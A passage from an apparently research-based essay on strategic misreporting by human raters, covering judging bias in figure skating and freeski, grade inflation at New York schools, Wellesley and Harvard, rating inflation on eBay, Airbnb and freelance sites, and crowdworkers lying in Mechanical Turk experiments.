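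Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, put such gaps on a common scale by dividing them by the standard deviation of the scores that judges give the same performance. The bias ranges from 24 percent of that spread in dressage to 47 percent in figure skating. Within one sport, the average bias can differ widely between countries. Science Norway reports that Russian ski-jumping judges gave compatriots an extra 0.22 style points, while the usual spread for a jump is 0.3 points. The same study found a larger bias among judges from countries that rank as more corrupt. This may reflect how acceptable people find it to bend rules in their own favour, and doesn't mean that anyone bribed the judges.

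A patriotic judge may sincerely think a compatriot skated better, so a higher score isn't necessarily a misreport. But patriotism can't explain vote trading, in which a judge favours another country's skater in return for the same treatment. Zitzewitz found signs of both vote trading and bloc voting in figure skating. In ski jumping, he found that judges instead compensated for a colleague's national bias.

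These reactions affect how to interpret the gap between a home judge's score and the rest of the panel's. Suppose five judges all think a performance deserves a 17, but the home judge gives it a 19.

- If the other four compensate by giving 16.5, the average is still 17. The gap between the home judge and the others is 2.5 points, but the athlete gains nothing.
- If two of the others are allies who also give 19, and the remaining two give 17, the average rises to 18.2. The gap is now only 1 point, because the allies have raised the average of "the others".

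A small gap can therefore hide the more serious problem. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the same athlete's results with and without a compatriot on the panel, which also captures the effect of the allies' help.

Zitzewitz links the difference between the sports to how judges were chosen. Ski jumping chose its Olympic judges centrally, and biased judges were less likely to be selected. In figure skating, national federations chose the judges, and biased judges were more likely to be sent. Skating judges therefore had a career incentive to be partisan that ski-jumping judges lacked.

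### Hiding and publishing judges' votes

The International Skating Union, figure skating's governing body, made judging anonymous after a judging scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics. A reasonable argument for secrecy is that a judge who has agreed to trade votes can't prove she kept the bargain, and a federation can't easily punish a judge whose score it can't identify. The pressure on reviewers after the OpenReview leak later showed the danger of exposing raters' identities.

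In skating, however, secrecy seems to have made favouritism worse. Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity* describes Zitzewitz's comparison of 16 competitions from 2000 to 2002, when the organisers posted judges' identities, with later ones, including 23 events from 2002 to 2004. At the 2002 Olympics, having a compatriot on the panel already raised a skater by about two places. A majority of the judges decided placings at the time, so one judge could seldom move a skater that far alone, which suggests that others were helping. The advantage grew after the votes became secret. Zitzewitz recommended publishing each judge's scores again, in a database that independent researchers could search.

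The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy, because the union changed the scoring system in the same reforms. The new system might have given partisan judges more scope even with their names attached. Still, if secrecy had broken up the vote trading as intended, the home advantage would probably have shrunk, but it grew. Secrecy also didn't end suspicions of vote trading. Zitzewitz (2014), in *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*, noted new allegations in figure skating during that year's Winter Olympics.

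The union restored named judging before the 2016–17 season, which let outsiders match scores to judges again. *Home country preference analysis* (2018) did so for every major international competition from October 2016 to December 2017.

Publishing votes probably discourages misreporting only if readers disapprove of it and can act on their disapproval. A skating federation that rewards loyalty can use published scores to check whether its judge was loyal. An Oregon fan would be unlikely to object to a ballot that ranks Oregon fourth.

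### Dropping the highest and lowest scores

In freeski halfpipe, skiers perform tricks along a large channel of snow. The organisers named the judges both before and after changing how they combined the scores. Until the 2018/19 season, a run's result was the average of five scores from 0 to 100. From then on, panels usually had six judges, and the organisers dropped the highest and lowest scores before averaging the rest.

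Krumer and colleagues analysed 29,383 scores for 5,305 runs, comparing each judge's score for a compatriot with the rest of the panel's scores for the same run.

| | All scores counted | Highest and lowest dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Extra points for a compatriot, all competitions | 0.365 | 0.125 |
| Extra points, men's finals | 0.635 | 0.105 |
| Extra points, women's finals | 0.477 | 0.468 |
| How often the home judge gave the top score, men | 28.1% | 19.4% |
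| How often the home judge gave the top score, women | 27.9% | 21.2% |
| *The same if judges were unbiased* | *20%* | *16.7%* |

Even under the old rule, the bias was small. An extra 0.365 points from one of five judges raises the average by 0.07 points, which matters only in a very close contest.

Judges might become more careful under the new rule because the official results show the dropped scores crossed out, and a judge whose high scores for compatriots are repeatedly crossed out looks partisan. As in the Volkswagen trial, though, an extreme score can have a small effect even when the rule drops it. Krumer and colleagues also cite two laboratory experiments on dividing a budget, in which people reported more honestly, or at least exaggerated less, when the rule ignored more of the extreme reports.

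Krumer and colleagues conclude that the new rule made individual judges more sincere, but their evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The overall drop of 0.240 points has a standard error of 0.168, so it could easily be chance. The larger panel could account for at most a fifth of the original bias disappearing. More seriously, only 12 of the 55 judges worked under both rules, so the later judges may simply have been fairer. From the 2019/20 season, an automatic alert also warned the head judge about large differences between scores.

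Dropping extreme scores may even encourage vote trading, since a partisan judge gains more with allies than alone. Zitzewitz thought both ski jumping and figure skating discarded too many scores, and that this may have contributed to the trading in skating. The freeski comparison would miss such trading, because allies' high scores would narrow the gap between the home judge and the rest, but there is no obvious sign of it. When a panel included a compatriot of the skier, the other judges scored men's runs 7.5 points higher than judges on panels without one, probably because the strongest skiing nations also supply many of the judges. That difference fell to 2.7 points under the new rule, whereas it should have grown if vote trading had spread.

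### Few rivals and a known stake

In these settings, people know who their rivals are and what they could win. A department at the Chinese firm had about a dozen employees, and a skater competes for a medal with perhaps three or four others. A freeski judge sees the effect of her score within minutes. The coaches had much less influence. About 60 of them voted, so moving a team five places on one ballot changed its average position by less than a tenth of a place, but they still distorted their rankings. Either they didn't work out how small the effect was, or they thought even a tiny chance of a place in a lucrative game was worth having, especially when the only penalty was mockery in the press.

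Most people who rate things for a living have much less reason to misreport. Someone who scores hundreds of strangers' answers for a company usually doesn't compete with any of them, gains nothing if one does well, and never learns what difference her score made. She therefore probably misreports less than the raters at the firm and on the judging panels, unless the way the company pays her gives her a reason to misreport.

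## Grade inflation and rating inflation

Professors who grade students and travellers who rate their hosts don't compete with the people they rate. Unlike colleagues who want the same promotion, they usually lose more by giving a low mark than by giving a high one, so when they misreport, they mostly give marks that are too high.

Suppose a professor thinks an essay deserves a B. If she gives it a B, the student may complain or take revenge in her teaching evaluations, but nobody complains about an A. The A hurts an employer who later hires the student because of it, and classmates whose own A's now mean less, but they are unlikely to trace the harm back to her.

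A teacher might give a student an undeserved A out of pity. That would be a deliberate false report but not a strategic one, because it benefits the student and not the teacher. Pity and self-interest can produce the same A, so researchers try to separate them by checking whether marks rise when the teacher has more to gain.

Grades can also rise without any false reports. If professors everywhere gradually start using an A to mean "good" when it used to mean "outstanding", a professor who gives good work an A is reporting what she believes. Evidence that standards have fallen therefore doesn't show that anyone misreported. More useful evidence comes from cases where the same work gets different marks depending on who grades it, who can see the mark or what the mark will be used to decide.

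### Exam scores just above the pass mark

New York's Regents exams, which pupils must pass to graduate from high school, are one such case. For many years, teachers marked their own school's exams. The usual pass mark was 65 out of 100, but 55 was enough for a lower diploma that the state was phasing out. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues analysed 1.6 million exams that New York City pupils took between 2004 and 2010.

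According to Andrews (2016), a score of 65 was five times as common as 64 in English and 14 times as common in history. If scores had reflected only the pupils' work, the two scores would have been about equally common.

To estimate how many scores teachers had raised, Dee and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the number of exams at each score, leaving out the scores near the pass marks. They then used the curve to predict how many exams would have received those scores if teachers hadn't raised any. Suppose the pass mark is 65 and the curve predicts 100 exams at each score from 60 to 65, but there are actually 60 at each score from 60 to 64 and 300 at 65. The 200 extra exams at 65 match the 200 missing below it, so teachers raised about 200 of the 600. In the real data, they raised about 6 percent of all exams, and 44 percent of those close enough to a pass mark for a small change to matter.

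Better teaching can't explain this pattern, because it would also have raised scores far from the pass mark. Pupils couldn't aim for exactly 65 either, since only the markers had the chart that converts points into a final score.

Honest correction of marking mistakes is a more serious alternative explanation, but it fits the scores poorly. State guidelines required a second marking of maths and science exams that scored 60 to 64, and a careful second marker would find some real mistakes. Those mistakes would go in both directions, however, and the corrected scores wouldn't stop exactly at the pass mark of 65, where nearly all the extra maths and science exams were. The English exam allows a finer check, because one more essay point usually added four points to the final score, lifting a 61 to 65 but a 60 only to 64. Honest corrections would therefore have partly refilled 64 with exams that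 had started at 60, yet 64 was at least as depleted as the scores just below it.

Scores on a June 2001 chemistry exam with only multiple-choice questions bunched at the pass marks, though less than on similar exams with written answers. A teacher who searches a failing essay for one more point may convince herself that she has found it, but she couldn't do this with multiple-choice answers.

In February 2011, *The Wall Street Journal* exposed the bunching, and in May the state banned schools from marking written answers a second time. The following year, about half the city's high schools took part in a trial in which teachers from other schools marked the June exams at central sites. By June 2013, all the high schools used central marking.

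| Share of exams near the 65 pass mark that teachers raised | June 2010 | June 2011 | June 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools that joined the 2012 trial | 73.2% | 17.2% | 0.4% |
| Other schools | 62.4% | 13.0% | 12.3% |

The drop in 2011 could reflect the bad publicity as well as the ban. The 2012 comparison is cleaner because both groups of schools had faced the same publicity and the same ban. Only the schools that still marked their own pupils' exams continued to raise scores. By 2013, the practice had disappeared everywhere.

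### Did the teachers gain anything?

Dee and colleagues compared schools under more and less pressure to produce good results. One comparison used an experiment in which randomly chosen schools were offered up to $3,000 per staff member for meeting a target based partly on Regents results.

| Schools compared | Share raised under more pressure | Share raised under less pressure |
|---|---|---|
| After and before new rules on school performance | 42.4% | 60.0% |
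| Missed or met the federal target in the previous year | 44.1% | 43.8% |
| Received a D or F, or an A or B, from the city | 43.4% | 42.1% |
| Could or couldn't earn the bonus | 41.3% | 44.2% |

The middle column isn't clearly higher, which suggests that teachers weren't raising scores to protect their school's reputation or their own pay. They also raised 37 percent of the near misses on optional advanced exams, so they weren't only trying to help pupils graduate. They were less likely to help pupils with many absences or a record of bad behaviour. Dee and colleagues conclude that altruism was an important motive.

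They reached this conclusion by ruling out formal incentives, but some informal ones remain. A pupil who fails may have to retake the course, which makes more work for the school. A teacher may also want to avoid an argument with the pupil's parents. None of the four comparisons would reveal either motive.

Manipulation also depended on the habits of groups of colleagues. Schools that raised many scores in one history exam usually did so in the other, which the same teachers probably marked. The correlation between the two exams was 0.78, compared with 0.3 or less for most other pairs of subjects. Where all of a subject's teachers had left between 2004–2006 and 2007–2009, the earlier level of manipulation barely predicted the later level.

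Pupils whose scores teachers had lifted over the pass mark were 17 percentage points more likely to graduate. But they were 10 percentage points less likely to meet the requirements for an advanced diploma, apparently because pupils who fail and retake an exam learn material that they need later.

Diamond and Persson (2016) found similar bunching above the grade boundaries in Swedish national maths tests. They estimated that a raised score led to between half a year and a year of additional education. Teachers tended to help pupils who had done worse than usual on the day of the test. Such a teacher may sincerely believe that the pupil deserves the higher grade, and may be right about the pupil's ability. But the score is supposed to describe what the pupil wrote that day, and the teacher knows that the raised score misreports it.

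### What a low grade costs a professor

University professors have more to lose from strict grading than the New York teachers did. Their students choose which courses to take, and universities use students' ratings of teaching when they decide on promotions. In *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College*, Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2014) measured what happened when a women's college in Massachusetts made some of its professors grade more strictly. From autumn 2004, the average grade in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students could not exceed a B+, or 3.33 on a scale where an A is 4. Science and economics departments already graded below that level, so the cap mainly affected the humanities and the other social sciences.

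Butcher and colleagues compared changes in the departments that had to lower their grades with changes in the others. Their grade estimates also adjust for each student's general level, so an intake of weaker students wouldn't explain the drop in grades.

| Outcome in departments that had to lower grades | Change relative to other departments |
|---|---|
| Average grade | −0.17 |
| Share of straight A's | −14 percentage points, from about 29% |
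| Enrolment in the capped courses | −18.6% |
| Enrolment in advanced courses, which had no cap | No significant change |
| Students choosing the subject as their major | About −30% |
| Students who "strongly recommend" the professor | −5 percentage points, from 61% |
| Students who don't recommend the professor | +2 percentage points, from 5% |

These enrolment figures overstate how many students left, because a student who switches from sociology to economics both lowers sociology's enrolment and raises that of economics. If two departments have 350 students each and 25 switch from one to the other, the gap between them grows by 50. A professor deciding how strictly to grade still has good reason to worry about losing those 25.

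The lower ratings of professors may not be pure retaliation. Students got prompt access to their grades only if they had submitted their ratings, so most presumably rated the professor before they knew their final grade. They did know about the cap, and had probably received marks during the term. Some may have lowered their ratings to punish the professor, and others because they honestly enjoyed a strictly graded course less, but in both cases the professor has the same incentive to be lenient.

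The study shows that professors benefit from grading leniently, but it doesn't prove that they had been misreporting. A historian who gave mostly A's before 2004 may have believed that an A was the right grade for good work. She may even have misreported more under the cap, if she had to give a B+ to an essay that she thought deserved an A−. Students with the weakest quantitative skills lost 0.33 grade points in the affected departments, about twice the average drop, which is the clearest sign that the earlier grades had concealed real differences.

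Butcher and colleagues also discuss why grading had become more lenient in the humanities than in the sciences. A maths professor can point to the line where a proof goes wrong, but it is harder to convince a student that her argument about a novel is weak. Small classes also make a low grade feel more personal.

Publishing information about grades can make grade inflation worse. In 1996, Cornell University began publishing the median grade for each course to put individual grades in context. More students then chose leniently graded courses, which accelerated grade inflation.

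By 2006, average grades in the departments affected by Wellesley's cap had risen slightly above it, and students worried that they would look worse than applicants from colleges that graded more generously. The college abolished the cap from autumn 2019 and now requires departments to discuss their grading every year, according to Wellesley College's *About the Grading Policy*.

### Harvard's limit on A grades

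Harvard has since decided to try a cap of its own. In October 2025, Amanda Claybaugh, its dean of undergraduate education, published a critical report, *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College*. Ryan (2025) wrote in *Harvard says it's been giving too many A grades to students* that about 60 percent of undergraduate grades were A's, up from 40 percent a decade earlier and less than a quarter 20 years earlier. According to a summary by Turning Point USA, a conservative campaign group, the report gave several causes. Some were self-interested, as professors feared that students would avoid their courses if they graded strictly, or would see them as harsher than their colleagues. Administrators had also appealed to professors' kindness by encouraging them to take students' personal hardships into account.

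*Harvard gives fewer As after report exposed massive grade inflation* (Bilger, 2026) reports that the share of straight A's fell from 60.2 percent in the previous year to 53.4 percent in the autumn term of 2025, before Harvard had introduced any limit on A's. Better students could account for part of a rise over 20 years, but students can hardly have become that much weaker within a year. Although some professors may have set harder work, most of the fall probably came from stricter grading of similar work. A dean's report was enough to change many grades, which suggests that professors had been giving A's they had doubts about.

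In May 2026, Harvard's faculty voted 458 to 201 to limit A's to 20 percent of the students in each course plus four more, with no limit on A-minuses. A seminar of 10 can have six A's, a class of 50 can have 14, and a lecture course of 200 can have 44. The policy takes effect in autumn 2027, according to Harvard FAS's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*, and Harvard will review it after three years. The faculty also voted to award internal honours by students' average percentile rank in their courses instead of by grade average. They rejected, by 364 votes to 292, a proposal to let courses replace letter grades with marks such as "satisfactory", according to CBS News' *Harvard will cap number of A grades awarded*.

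A faculty subcommittee called grade inflation a "collective-action problem" in a statement quoted by Kornick (2026) in *Harvard faculty vote to cap 'A' grades at 20%*. The Wellesley results support this description, because a professor who becomes strict alone loses students to her colleagues. A university-wide rule removes that penalty but not the competition between universities. Critics of the cap argued that it could hurt Harvard students who apply to graduate schools alongside people with higher grades. Princeton adopted a policy against grade inflation and later withdrew it, as Axios' *Harvard votes on limiting "A" grades* (2026) notes. The cap also lets a professor who wants to avoid complaints give an A-minus to everyone who misses an A.

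### Rising ratings in an online labour market

Ratings have also risen in online markets, even though raters there are often strangers with little reason to care about each other. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2017) studied a website where employers hire freelance workers and the two rate each other afterwards. Their paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run*, used data covering more than ten years and more than 5 million transactions.

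Scores may have risen because workers improved or because the worst ones left. To check, Filippas and colleagues compared the scores with other signs of employers' satisfaction, including the wording of their written comments. If employers describe a job in the same terms as before but give it more stars, their standards have fallen. Greater satisfaction explained part of the rise, but at least 35 to 45 percent of it came from lower standards.

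Their model of how this happens assumes that people who read a rating judge it against what is normal on the site, and that a rater is worse off in some way for giving a rating that readers will consider bad. A simplified version shows why the scores keep rising. Suppose the work on the site deserves 2, 3, 4 or 5 stars equally often, so the average honest rating is 3.5. Suppose also that no employer wants to give less than the current average, because that might lose the worker future jobs.

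1. Employers raise the 2s and 3s to 3.5, and the new average is (3.5 + 3.5 + 4 + 5)/4 = 4.
2. Anything below 4 now looks bad, so they raise the 2s and 3s to 4, and the average becomes 4.25.
3. They now raise the 4s as well, and the average becomes 4.44.

The average keeps climbing towards 5, although the quality of the work never changes. An honest rating does more damage as this happens, since a 3 is only half a star below average at the start, but near the end even a 4 is almost a full star below it.

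In this model, raters might avoid giving low ratings because they fear complaints or would feel guilty. In the published version, *Reputation inflation* (2022), Filippas and colleagues trace the pressure to raters' desire not to harm the worker, which means that much of the inflation comes from kindness. Raters lose little by being kind in this way, because the next employer is the one who hires a worker whose rating is too high.

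As with university grades, the rise could be a harmless change in what the stars mean, but a new type of feedback on the website provided evidence against this. Employers were candid while this feedback was private, and the scores began to inflate when the website suddenly made it public. Publication couldn't have made the workers better, and employers are unlikely to have honestly become easier to please at that moment. They evidently had criticisms that they were willing to share with the website but not with the worker's future employers.

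This is some of the best evidence of deliberate misreporting in the field, because the private feedback comes close to showing what the raters believed. But it isn't a randomised experiment. The website changed the rule for everyone at once, so another change around the same time could have contributed. A harmless shift in what the stars mean can't explain the loss of information. Once most workers have close to five stars, a future employer can't tell the excellent from the adequate.

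### Fear of retaliation on eBay and Airbnb

Raters have a more selfish reason to be generous when the person they rate can rate them back. On eBay, buyers and sellers once rated each other publicly, and each could see the other's rating before leaving their own. A seller could wait for the buyer's rating and respond to a negative one with another negative rating. So a buyer who received a broken lamp might give a positive rating, or none, to protect her own reputation.

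*Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examined such patterns on eBay and other platforms, then tested two alternatives in laboratory markets. In one, neither side could see the other's rating until both had submitted theirs or the deadline had passed. In the other, buyers could also give sellers a rating that sellers couldn't answer. Because the experimenters knew exactly what each seller had delivered, they could compare it with the rating. The changes made ratings more accurate, and participants trusted each other more and traded more efficiently. In 2008, eBay took the stronger step of barring sellers from giving buyers negative ratings.

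*Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2018) reports a large randomised experiment that tested the first idea on customers of Airbnb, the short-term rental website. In the control group, Airbnb published each review as soon as someone submitted it. In the treatment group, it hid the first review until the other side had also written one.

Suppose a guest thinks her host deserves three stars. In the control group, she may give five, because the host could read a three-star review and then describe her as a difficult guest, which might lead other hosts to refuse her next booking. In the treatment group, the host has to write his review before he can see hers, so her rating can't provoke a bad review or encourage a good one in return.

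Hiding the reviews reduced both retaliation and the exchange of compliments, and ratings fell as a result. Airbnb formed the groups at random, so differences between the flats can't explain the fall. The lower ratings are good evidence that some guests and hosts had been misreporting for their own benefit. They don't show how much inflation remained, because hiding a review for a few days doesn't stop people from inflating it out of kindness. A guest who liked her host still knows that he and his future guests will eventually read her review.

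Fradkin and colleagues also found that the more candid reviews did not reduce adverse selection, the problem of bad sellers staying in a market because buyers can't recognise them.

Private feedback made raters more honest in these markets, whereas figure-skating judges showed more favouritism after their votes became anonymous. The effects differ because the pressure comes from different people. An Airbnb guest who worries about the host's reaction has less reason to misreport if he can't see her review. Anonymity instead shields a skating judge who wants to help her own country from critics who might notice, so she has less reason to be honest.

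### Customers who say nothing

High average ratings can also come from people who never misreport. Suppose 100 guests stay in a flat. Eighty think it deserves five stars and 20 think three, so the true average is 4.6. If 70 percent of the satisfied guests write a review but only 40 percent of the others do, the website receives 56 fives and 8 threes. The published average is then 4.75, although every review is sincere.

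Fradkin and Holtz (2022), in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, tested for this kind of selective reporting with another randomised experiment on Airbnb. Guests who had stayed at listings without reviews were offered a coupon for writing one. The additional reviews were more negative on average, as in the example, where the 36 silent guests would have given an average rating of 4.33. Some dissatisfied guests therefore leave no review, so a high average alone is weak evidence that reviewers are dishonest.

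This also complicates the experiment on hidden reviews. Hiding reviews led more people to write them, so some of the drop in ratings may have come from dissatisfied guests who would otherwise have stayed silent, not from reviewers becoming more honest. Any guests who would have stayed silent for fear of retaliation would still have been responding to an incentive, but by withholding a report instead of giving a false one.

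Selective reporting is a much smaller problem in the studies of grades. Every New York exam in the data had a score, and nearly all Wellesley students rated their professors. Selective reporting also can't easily explain the inflation after private feedback became public, unless the change also made dissatisfied employers stop giving feedback.

### Staff appraisals that decide pay

Managers usually have to rate their staff, and they have to work with them afterwards. In 1951, Taylor and Wherry predicted that managers would give higher ratings when the ratings affected pay or promotion than when an organisation collected them only for research or training. Later studies were about evenly divided on this prediction. *Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) combined the results of 22 of these studies in a meta-analysis with a total sample of 57,775.

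They found that ratings with consequences were about a third of a standard deviation higher than research ratings. If ratings follow a bell curve, that would move an average employee from the 50th percentile of the research ratings to about the 63rd. The size of the effect also helps explain why the earlier studies disagreed, because a study with 50 ratings of each type would detect a difference of this size less than half the time.

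The higher ratings could reflect better work, if employees try harder when a rating will decide their pay. Some laboratory studies rule this out by having participants rate the same written or filmed performance for different purposes. The effect was smaller in the laboratory than among practising managers who rated their own staff. Better work in real offices might explain part of that gap. But we would also expect a gap if managers are lenient because of a rating's consequences, since a person on film can't complain, resign or lose a pay rise.

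The meta-analysis can't separate a manager's concern for her staff from her self-interest. A generous rating helps an employee get a pay rise at the company's expense, and it also saves the manager an unpleasant conversation. Someone who anonymously rates a stranger's work for research has neither reason to be generous.

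## Crowdworkers' responses to pay and quality checks

Crowdworkers do small jobs for strangers on online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, which was built for research studies. They might label photographs, rate websites or fill in questionnaires, and they are usually paid per task. They don't compete with the people they rate and have no reason to flatter them. They mainly want to get paid, preferably without spending too long on the work.

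Complaints about bad data from crowdworkers often lump together three kinds of behaviour. Carelessness is answering with little effort, such as clicking through a questionnaire without reading it. Lying for pay is knowingly giving a false answer to get paid or admitted to the study. Steering is knowingly giving a false answer to change what the study finds or how its results are used. A worker who falsely claims to own a dog so that she can take a $2 survey of dog owners is lying for pay. A dog owner who gives a brand of dog food a bad rating because her sister works for a competitor is steering. Both are strategic misreports, but only the second worker is trying to influence the results.

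### Reports that nobody can check

In *Honesty in an Online Labor Market*, Suri, Goldstein and Mason (2011) asked Mechanical Turk workers to roll a die in private and report the number, with higher numbers earning more. Nobody can tell whether a single reported six is a lie, but honest rolls average 3.5, and the workers reported 3.91 on average. This excess was about 16 percent of what it would have been if every worker had claimed a six, (3.91 − 3.5)/(6 − 3.5). In the envelope experiment, the corresponding figure was about 20 percent for students when they could underrate their rivals.

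When workers had to report 30 die rolls instead of one, their average was only 3.57, or 3 percent of the way from the 3.5 expected of honest reports to the maximum of 6. Workers apparently lied less when lying was easier to detect. An honest worker's average over 30 rolls would exceed 4.5 less than once in a thousand times, so anyone who reports a series of fives and sixes stands out.

Anonymity may also increase dishonesty. In *Further from the Truth*, Dickinson and McEvoy (2020) compared people's honesty in person, online and on Mechanical Turk, and found more dishonesty when money was at stake and in the most anonymous settings.

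Corrigan-Gibbs, Gupta and colleagues, in *Deterring cheating in online environments*, measured cheating directly among 2,378 Mechanical Turk participants and 632 students taking online exams in India. They found significant cheating in both groups. An honour code made little difference, but a stern warning about the consequences roughly halved the cheating. In another Mechanical Turk experiment, however, an oath to tell the truth reduced the share of people telling big lies by roughly 27 percent. The oath had no effect on shirking, which is a good reason to treat lying and carelessness as separate problems. Workers who promise to be honest may report honestly but still put little effort into the task.

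*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) tested ways to reduce carelessness by giving workers various social and financial incentives as they analysed the content of a website. The questions had known answers and the workers had nothing to gain from a wrong one, so any improvement had to come from greater care or better understanding. Workers did better than chance, although the results depended heavily on the difficulty of the question. The incentives that helped combined money with a request to think about how other workers would answer. Most of the others had weak effects.

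### When agreement pays better than truth

An employer who doesn't know the right answers can't pay workers for accuracy, but can pay them based on how their reports compare with one another. This method, called peer prediction, depends on workers choosing to be truthful even when other strategies may pay more. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online experiment on whether they do.

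They presented the payment rule as a Halloween story. A group of children visits a house that is equally likely to be type A or type B. At a type A house, 20 percent of the sweets are M&M's and the rest are gummy bears, while at a type B house 70 percent are M&M's. Each child secretly receives one sweet. A clown then asks all of them what they got and pays each child according to her own claim and that of another child chosen at random:

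| | The other player claims M&M's | The other player claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| She claims M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| She claims gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

If the other players are truthful, a player does best by being truthful too. Suppose she has received M&M's. This makes a type B house more likely, and the chance that another player also received M&M's is about 59 percent. If she tells the truth, she earns 0.59 × $1.50 + 0.41 × $0.10, or about $0.92 on average. If she claims gummy bears, she earns 0.59 × $0.30 + 0.41 × $1.20, or about $0.67. Telling the truth also earns her more when she has gummy bears. When all players are truthful, each earns an average of $0.91 per round.

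But if all the players claim M&M's in every round, whatever they received, the clown pays each of them the maximum of $1.50 every time and learns nothing about the house. No player gains by switching alone, because a player who claims gummy bears when the others claim M&M's gets only $0.30.

Workers on Mechanical Turk played this game in groups of three for 20 rounds. They couldn't talk to each other, but after each round they saw a summary of what the others had claimed. Each player received $1.00 for taking part plus her average reward, so always claiming M&M's could raise her total from about $1.91 to $2.50.

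Many players adopted the profitable strategy of always claiming M&M's. The share of games in which everybody did so rose from 8 percent at the start to about 46 percent by the end. A third of players used this strategy throughout, and another third switched to it. Only about 15 percent were truthful in every round, and 5 percent of games ended with everyone telling the truth.

Gao and colleagues then tried to make coordination harder. In one version, unanimous claims of either sweet paid $1.50, so the payments no longer made one sweet the best choice. Twice as many players started out truthful, but players in 36 percent of the games still settled on gummy bears. In the exit survey, players said they had coordinated on gummy bears because they were slightly more common overall, at 55 percent of sweets.

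Two further versions had four players and based each person's pay on the claims of the other three. In one of these, players earned only $0.15 if they all made the same claim, but an average of $0.50 if they all told the truth. Almost no groups became unanimous, and none settled on telling the truth. By the last round, 26 percent of players were always claiming M&M's. That claim could still pay well, because a player who made it got $1.50 whenever exactly two of the other three did the same.

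A comparison group of workers received $0.90 a round whatever they claimed, and two thirds of them told the truth throughout. Gao and colleagues suggest that honesty was the easiest option because these workers had nothing to gain from working out a strategy.

The workers on flat pay also played alone and never saw anyone else's claims, so they couldn't have learned to copy them. Some of the difference may therefore come from isolation rather than pay. The instructions also made lying seem acceptable by explaining that players could claim either sweet and that the clown couldn't check. Workers might be more cautious in an ordinary job if they fear having their work rejected.

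Telling the truth also took no effort in this game, because the sweet appeared on the screen. Judging whether a long article is misleading requires reading it, and a worker on flat pay has no incentive to do so, even though she has no reason to lie. Gao and colleagues therefore think peer prediction may be better suited to tasks where answering honestly takes much more effort than answering strategically.

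Despite these limits, the experiment is among the clearest evidence that crowdworkers misreport strategically. The players knew what they had received, and many of them reported something else when it paid to do so. But they had no stake in what the clown believed about the house, so the experiment is evidence of lying for pay, not of steering.

### Newer payments for honesty

The obvious remedy is a payment rule under which telling the truth earns the most. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) shows how to do this for reports with two possible answers, by adjusting the payments so that universal truthfulness earns more than any other stable pattern of play. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule likewise removes the profit from always giving the same answer. In simulations based on peer evaluations from large online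 courses, newer rules made truth-telling considerably more robust than early rules did. But simulated players follow the payments, and the workers in the four-player Halloween games didn't become truthful when unanimity stopped paying.

The Bayesian truth serum instead asks people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then rewards answers that prove more common than people predicted. John and colleagues (2012), in a study described by Gao and colleagues, anonymously surveyed psychologists about questionable research practices. Those paid under the truth serum admitted to more of them than a control group did. Later tests on Mechanical Turk used questions about random events, where chance determines how often each honest answer should appear. The truth serum moved answers closer to those frequencies.

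It is hard to know why the truth serum works. Few workers could calculate what it will pay them, so they have to take the researcher's word that honesty pays best. Being told this may improve their answers even if the formula has no effect. Shaw and colleagues used a description of the truth serum as one of their incentives, so their experiment can't separate the formula's effect from the message's.

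A newer rule called peer betting asks a respondent only for her answer and pays her as if she had bet on how other people will answer. In an online experiment, it encouraged people to make the effort to acquire information and to report it. Researchers have proposed more than 25 mechanisms for rewarding truthful answers that nobody can verify, but the evidence that they make people more truthful is limited and mostly weak. The simpler mechanisms are easier to explain to workers, and so easier to test.

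### False claims of eligibility

Outside experiments on honesty, workers have the clearest incentive to lie when a study accepts only certain people. A survey of diabetics, for example, pays nothing to a worker who says she doesn't have diabetes. When workers have nothing to gain by lying, they describe themselves quite consistently. Of 207 people who gave their gender, age, education and income in two separate Mechanical Turk studies around 2010, only one changed an answer.

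In *Lie for a Dime*, Chandler and Paolacci (2017) ran four studies on Mechanical Turk and found that a substantial number of workers misrepresented themselves to qualify for studies, claiming whatever demographic traits, product ownership or other characteristics they needed. Some lied when the criteria were explicit. Others worked out the criteria after being turned away from a study, or guessed them from experience with similar studies.

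Even a low rate of lying can ruin a study of a rare group. If 1,000 workers answer a screening question about a condition that 2 percent of them have, and 5 percent of the others falsely claim to have it, the study will admit 20 people with the condition and 49 without it.

- The 20 people with the condition qualify honestly.
- Of the remaining 980, 49 lie and also qualify.

More than 95 percent of the workers told the truth, but 49 of the 69 participants (71 percent) were impostors. If half of the workers had the condition, the same rate of lying would make only 5 percent of the sample impostors. A researcher who knows only that most workers are honest can therefore badly misjudge the share of impostors in her sample.

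In a randomised experiment at the University of Pennsylvania, though not on crowdworkers, Holly Fernandez Lynch and her co-authors tested whether larger payments lead to more lying. They asked people whether they had recently had a flu shot. In the control group, whose payment didn't depend on the answer, 52.2 percent said yes, according to Penn Medicine. The researchers told the other groups that only people with a recent flu shot could take part, for $5, $10 or $20. Langkammer, writing for the Penn Memory Center, reports that between 10.5 and 22.8 percent of people in these groups lied to qualify. Only the 48 percent or so without a recent flu shot had a reason to lie, so roughly a fifth to a half of them did. The size of the payment made no significant difference. This fits the other experiments, in which people lied somewhat when it paid but didn't simply maximise their earnings.

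Some workers lie about where they live, because many studies admit only people in certain countries. In 2018, researchers noticed a wave of poor answers on Mechanical Turk and suspected automated programs. Moss and Litman, in *After the Bot Scare*, traced many of these answers to workers who were hiding their location behind server farms, and concluded that the problems came from foreign workers rather than bots. Their employer, CloudResearch, sells tools for blocking such workers, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Workers who lie about their location could give bad answers without intending to distort the results, for example if they struggle with English.

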